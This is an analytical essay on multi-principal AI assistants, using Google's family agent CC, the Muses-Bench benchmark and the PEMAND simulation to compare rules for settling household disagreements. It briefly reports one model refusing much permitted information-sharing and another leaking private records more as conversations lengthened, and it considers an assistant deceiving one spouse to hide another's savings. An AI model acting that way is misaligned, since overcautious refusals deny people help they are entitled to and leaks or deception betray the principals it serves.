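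Google's AI agent CC now has its own Google account. Up to six people can send it information, and it sees only what each of them chooses to share. *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family's unpaid intern* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that CC can keep a family calendar, fill in school permission slips and plan a week's meals, and that it asks for missing details. It does not submit forms or make payments on its own. Members also get a shared brief each morning. *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos* (Lilly, 2026) describes the brief as covering who needs to be where, what remains to be done and what was finished the day before.

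These rules let each member control what CC knows and leave the last step of any payment to a human, but they do not settle whose instructions CC follows. Suppose a husband asks CC to put his mother's clinic appointment on Saturday, and his wife then asks it to keep that day free for her sister's visit. Oberoi mentions no rule for such a conflict. CC could ask them both, follow whoever wrote last, or follow whoever set CC up. Each of these is a decision rule, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

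CC's memory raises a similar problem. Oberoi expects it to learn details such as a usual grocery item or a favourite restaurant, and Сизов (2026), in *«CC» від Google — це ШІ агент, що допомагає сім'ям вести домашнє господарство*, describes it as a memory for the whole group. If CC stores a restaurant as the family's favourite, it treats the household as holding the preference, although the restaurant may be only the husband's favourite.

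Somebody also has to run the assistant. Oberoi gives the example of parents who automatically forward email from their child's school. The parent who already deals with that email will probably set up the forwarding and correct CC's mistakes, so CC may save the family time while giving one person a new chore. That parent also gains some influence, because CC's information about the family depends largely on what she forwards. Children have no such influence. Сизов points out that CC is open only to people in the United States aged 18 or over, so a teenager isn't allowed to use it, even if half the entries in the family calendar are hers.

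### Several people in one role

A shared assistant has several principals, but developers have mostly trained language models to serve one, partly because of how chats are formatted. Software passes a conversation to the model as messages in a few fixed roles, usually one each for the developer's instructions, the user and the model's replies. If a wife, her husband and his mother all write, the software puts their messages into the single user role, with their names attached. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that training has the same limitation, because it typically reduces preferences to a single reward.

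Yang and colleagues describe a shared assistant's task as choosing the action a that maximises

w1·U1(a) + w2·U2(a) + … + wN·UN(a)

from the actions that the rules allow. U_i(a) measures how well the action serves person i, and w_i is the priority that person gets. This is the weighted sum from the collective model of the household, with two kinds of rule added. One protects private information. The other stops the assistant from carrying out a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone senior.

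They turned this into a test called Muses-Bench and gave it to 26 models. In one task, people of different ranks send instructions at the same time, and the model has to decide which to accept and then carry them out. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. The best models scored about 97 out of 100 at picking the right instructions, but they carried them out less accurately when people disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible instructions to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%.

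In another task, the model has to share confidential records, such as salaries, with people who are entitled to see them and refuse everyone else, including people who lie about their authority. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked anything, scoring 99.9 for privacy, but it scored only 60.4 for usefulness to people who had permission. At home, this might mean refusing to tell the wife what time to drive her mother-in-law to the clinic. Claude Sonnet 5 was more useful, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, which could be a problem for a family that might talk to its assistant for years.

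Scheduling a meeting was the hardest task. GLM-5.3, the best model at this, succeeded in 80.1% of cases overall, 85.2% when people fully disclosed their availability and 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it. Failures included proposing a time that someone had already ruled out and assuming that a person who had not replied was free. Success was less likely in larger groups.

Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that would not show what weights a family should use, because Yang and colleagues set the priorities in advance. In the task with conflicting instructions, each person has an authority level from 1 to 10 and the higher level wins, while in the scheduling task everyone counts equally. The people are imaginary employees, and in the privacy and scheduling tasks another language model plays them. Yang and colleagues warn that their ranks are not a recommendation.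 They think authority in a real system should come from ownership, delegation or consent that people can check, and that ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce inequalities of power.

It would be hard to give the husband's mother a number from 1 to 10, since she may outrank her son by age but have no money of her own.

### Predicting what a family will do

A designer might hope to avoid choosing weights by having the assistant predict what the family would have decided and then do that. *PEMAND* (Sun, Sameen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such predictions by simulating a family discussion. The system turns survey answers about each member into a short first-person account of their life. It then adds the member's own attitudes, the expectations of the rest of the household and the limits set by the household's resources, such as how many cars it has.

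A language model then plays each member, and each simulated member proposes a decision without seeing the others' proposals. The system combines these proposals, for instance by adding up the trips each person plans to make or taking a majority vote on whether to move house. The simulated members discuss the result for several rounds, while a moderator, also a language model, rejects anything out of character or impossible. If they still disagree at the end, the system uses the median of their answers or, for a yes-or-no question, the majority's answer.

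Sun and colleagues tested PEMAND on national and regional survey data about travel and moving house, and it predicted households' decisions better than the leading alternatives. A transport planner needs accurate predictions of how many trips families will make, but an assistant that advises one of those families has a different job.

If such a system had accurately simulated Lakshmi's household in Madras, it would have predicted that her father-in-law would refuse to pay for fruit and that she would go without it. An assistant acting on that prediction would have refused her too. When researchers judge a system by how well it matches past decisions, it gets credit for predicting that the person who usually gives way will do so again. PEMAND is also built so that limited resources override obligations to the family, and those obligations override what a member wants. Many households may work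 like this, but an assistant that based its advice on that order would encourage the mother to go on putting herself last.

An assistant could still use predictions, for example to warn the wife that her husband will probably reject a plan unless it includes a date for his mother's treatment. If it also asked the real members what they wanted before they talked, it could compare their answers with the final decisions. If one person's proposals were missing from those decisions month after month, the assistant would have a reason to ask her about it, though the others may have persuaded her each time with better arguments.

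### Deciding who takes part

Suppose the wife and husband with one sum of savings set up an assistant and leave out his mother, who doesn't use email. They both prefer the clinic to the roof, so the assistant rules out the roof, which is her first choice. If it adds up the couple's utilities with equal weights, the clinic gets 16, the school fees 10 and the roof 7. She would get her treatment, but only because her relatives and the assistant had arranged it without asking her. Making her a principal would let her say what she wants and let the others find out why she ranks the clinic last.

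The nephew and his parents do not live in the house, but they lose the most if nobody pays his school fees. The assistant could tell the family about their situation without treating them as principals. It might say when the school needs the money, whether the boy's other relatives can help, and whether his mother once paid for the wife's own schooling. The family could then consider the mother's claim without the assistant arguing for it. Giving the boy equal weight in the sum would be a much bigger step, because that alone could change the choice from the clinic to the fees.

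An assistant also needs to know which role a person is speaking in, and the name on a message does not show this. The wife may be asking for the fees as a sister, and the husband may be asking for the clinic as a son. A chat format with a separate slot for each person would still put everything the husband says as a son, a husband and a wage earner in one slot. The assistant could ask him which role he is speaking in, but only when his answer would change what it does. If he writes that "we" can't afford the roof this year, it could check whether all three agreed. It should apply the answer only to this decision, because next week he may be speaking for himself.

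The mother may answer differently if she can talk to the assistant alone. But her son could work out what she had said even if the assistant kept her words out of the morning brief. If she privately moved the clinic above the school fees, the clinic would win the family's vote and the assistant would suddenly recommend it. So before using a private answer, the assistant should tell her what the others might infer and ask whether she wants it to go ahead. If she doesn't, it could suggest a step that makes sense whatever she said, such as asking a doctor how a year's delay would affect her.

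Private conversations also allow people to hide money. In the Philippines and Kenya, people made different choices when a spouse or relatives could see what they did, so an assistant with access to everyone's accounts could change how a family behaves just by being there. But if it helped the wife hide her savings by telling a false story, it would be deceiving her husband, who is also its principal. It could instead refuse to discuss any member's private account with the others. It would have to refuse even when there was nothing to hide, because otherwise a refusal would reveal that there was something.

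### Four rules for the same savings

Once the designer has settled who takes part, the assistant still needs a rule for disagreements. Four possible rules would work out as follows for the three members of this household:

| Rule | What the savings pay for | Likely failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account holder decides | School fees if it is the wife, clinic if the husband, roof if the mother | Whoever set up the assistant becomes head of the household | Other members stop asking it for things |
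| Equal weights | Clinic, if everyone is honest | People exaggerate | Scores become more extreme over time |
| The family's custom decides | It depends on who earned the money | Whoever explains the custom bends it | Members describe the custom differently, or the same person keeps losing |
| Custom decides, within limits that protect each person | Clinic if delay would seriously harm the mother and she accepts treatment, otherwise whatever custom says | Outsiders' standards crowd out the family's, or a need stays hidden | The limits apply constantly, or never apply although someone is ill |

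Other Google products for the home already use something like the account-holder rule. In Google Home, an admin can add and remove people, while Google describes members as having limited permissions, with access to settings that the admin can turn on or off. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, household managers decide whether guests and children can use the assistant to search the home's video history. The rule is clear, and someone has to be able to block access from a stolen phone. But being good with settings is a poor reason to put someone in control of the savings. In Lakshmi's household, the account holder would presumably have been her father-in-law, who could also have seen every request she made.

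Giving everyone's preferences equal weight avoids handing one person control, but it depends on honest answers. Suppose the assistant asks everyone to score each option from 0 to 10. The wife's true scores are 10 for the fees, 6 for the clinic and 2 for the roof. Her husband's are 0, 10 and 5, and his mother's are 6, 3 and 10.

| | School fees | Clinic | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 16 | 19 | 17 |
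| The wife claims 10, 0 and 0 | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| The husband then claims 0, 10 and 10 | 16 | 13 | 20 |

The wife exaggerates how much she wants the school fees and gets them instead of the clinic. Her husband, who gets nothing from the fees, responds by exaggerating how much he wants the roof, so the household gets the roof instead. Both would have preferred the clinic, which they would have got by telling the truth.

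Yang and colleagues draw on a 2020 paper by Arnaud Fickinger, Simon Zhuang, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, which studies this problem as a "multi-principal assistance game". In an assistance game, an AI system tries to help people whose preferences it must infer from what they do. If it serves several people, each may have a reason to mislead it. Fickinger and colleagues considered a setting in which people first act for themselves, so anyone who pretends to want something has to act on the pretence and live with the results. If the wife had to put some of her own earnings towards the fees before the assistant gave them a high score, she would have less reason to exaggerate. But the mother has no earnings, so the same test would make her look as if she wanted nothing.

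Under a customary rule, nobody has to score anything. In this family, who has the strongest claim depends on who earned the money. The rule can include a debt or duty that equal weights would leave out. If the savings came from the husband's wages, the assistant could remind him of what he owes his mother, even though she has asked for nothing. A design based on Menkiti's philosophy, which puts duties to the community before rights, might work this way.

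The assistant has to learn the custom from somebody, and people may disagree about it, as the mourners in Auhelawa disagreed about which kind of feast they were attending. It would be safer to ask each member separately, before there is any money to argue about. If their accounts differ, the assistant could set out the differences and let them decide. Otherwise it would be enforcing one person's version of the family's tradition.

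Software can also make a custom stricter. A harsh rule may be tolerable partly because people can get round it, for example by hiding rice or pretending to have no savings. If an assistant recorded every purchase and reminded everyone who was entitled to what, people would lose that freedom, even though nobody had changed the rule.

With protections for each person, custom would decide only among options that leave everyone with a minimum of food, safety and medical care. This is closer to Gyekye's moderate communitarianism, which lets people question what their community asks of them. In the formula for a shared assistant, the minimum would restrict the allowed actions, as the privacy rules do. Giving the mother's preferences more weight would not have the same effect, because she wants the roof. If a doctor thought that delaying her medical care would do her serious harm, a minimum for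 health would rule out spending the savings on the roof or the school fees, even if the money came from the wife's trading.

The mother could still refuse the treatment, provided she knew what it would do for her and answered in private. The choice between the roof and the fees would then follow custom. The assistant could not make the family pay the clinic in any case, but it could decline to help spend the money elsewhere and explain why.

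Somebody has to set the minimum, but a technology company that sets it for every household may mistake its own customs for basic needs. A family that eats less during a religious fast, for example, does not need an assistant to intervene. Sometimes no option will meet the minimum for everyone, as when the roof is about to fall in and the mother needs urgent treatment. The assistant then has no rule to apply and should say so. It may also fail to intervene when someone does need help, because a minimum cannot protect a person whose illness never comes up in conversation.

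Despite these problems, protected custom has the best case of the four for decisions that could seriously harm someone. It leaves room for obligations that equal weights ignore, and it does not depend on the mother having much influence or putting herself first. For meals and Saturday outings, the minimum will rarely matter, and the family could take turns. However, this argument rests on an invented family, and neither Muses-Bench nor PEMAND provides evidence about which rule real families would consider fair, or whether they would keep using an assistant that followed it.

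### How someone objects

Yang and colleagues think users should be able to contest a shared assistant's decisions. CC leaves payments to a person, so users could object before a payment is made, but the husband could approve one at night and his mother might not learn about it until the next morning. For a large sum, the assistant could instead tell all the principals and wait a few days. If the mother does not read email, it would have to reach her by phone or through a speaker in the kitchen.

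An objection should delay a payment but not block it permanently. If anyone could block it permanently, a stalemate would favour whoever already controlled the savings, and the school's deadline would pass. The assistant could use the delay to ask the objector what she would accept and whether the others know her reason. If the objection concerns one of the protected interests, such as her health, the assistant should stop helping with the payment until the group has dealt with it.

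Some people will not object even when they have the chance. Nhanu, the Tamang trader, sat quietly while her brothers gave away her bronze bowl. An assistant that treated silence as agreement would have recorded her consent. An assistant could instead check with her privately, or let anyone ask for more time anonymously, though in a household of three the others could probably guess who had asked. The nephew's mother has no way to object unless the wife speaks for her.

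People also need to be able to leave the assistant without losing everything in it. Google warns that if the manager of a family group deletes the group, the family loses access to shared storage. An assistant that has run a household for ten years might hold a wife's medical appointments, her receipts and a record of what she lent her sister. If she leaves the marriage, she should be able to copy her own records and, before her husband becomes the assistant's only user, delete what she told it in private.
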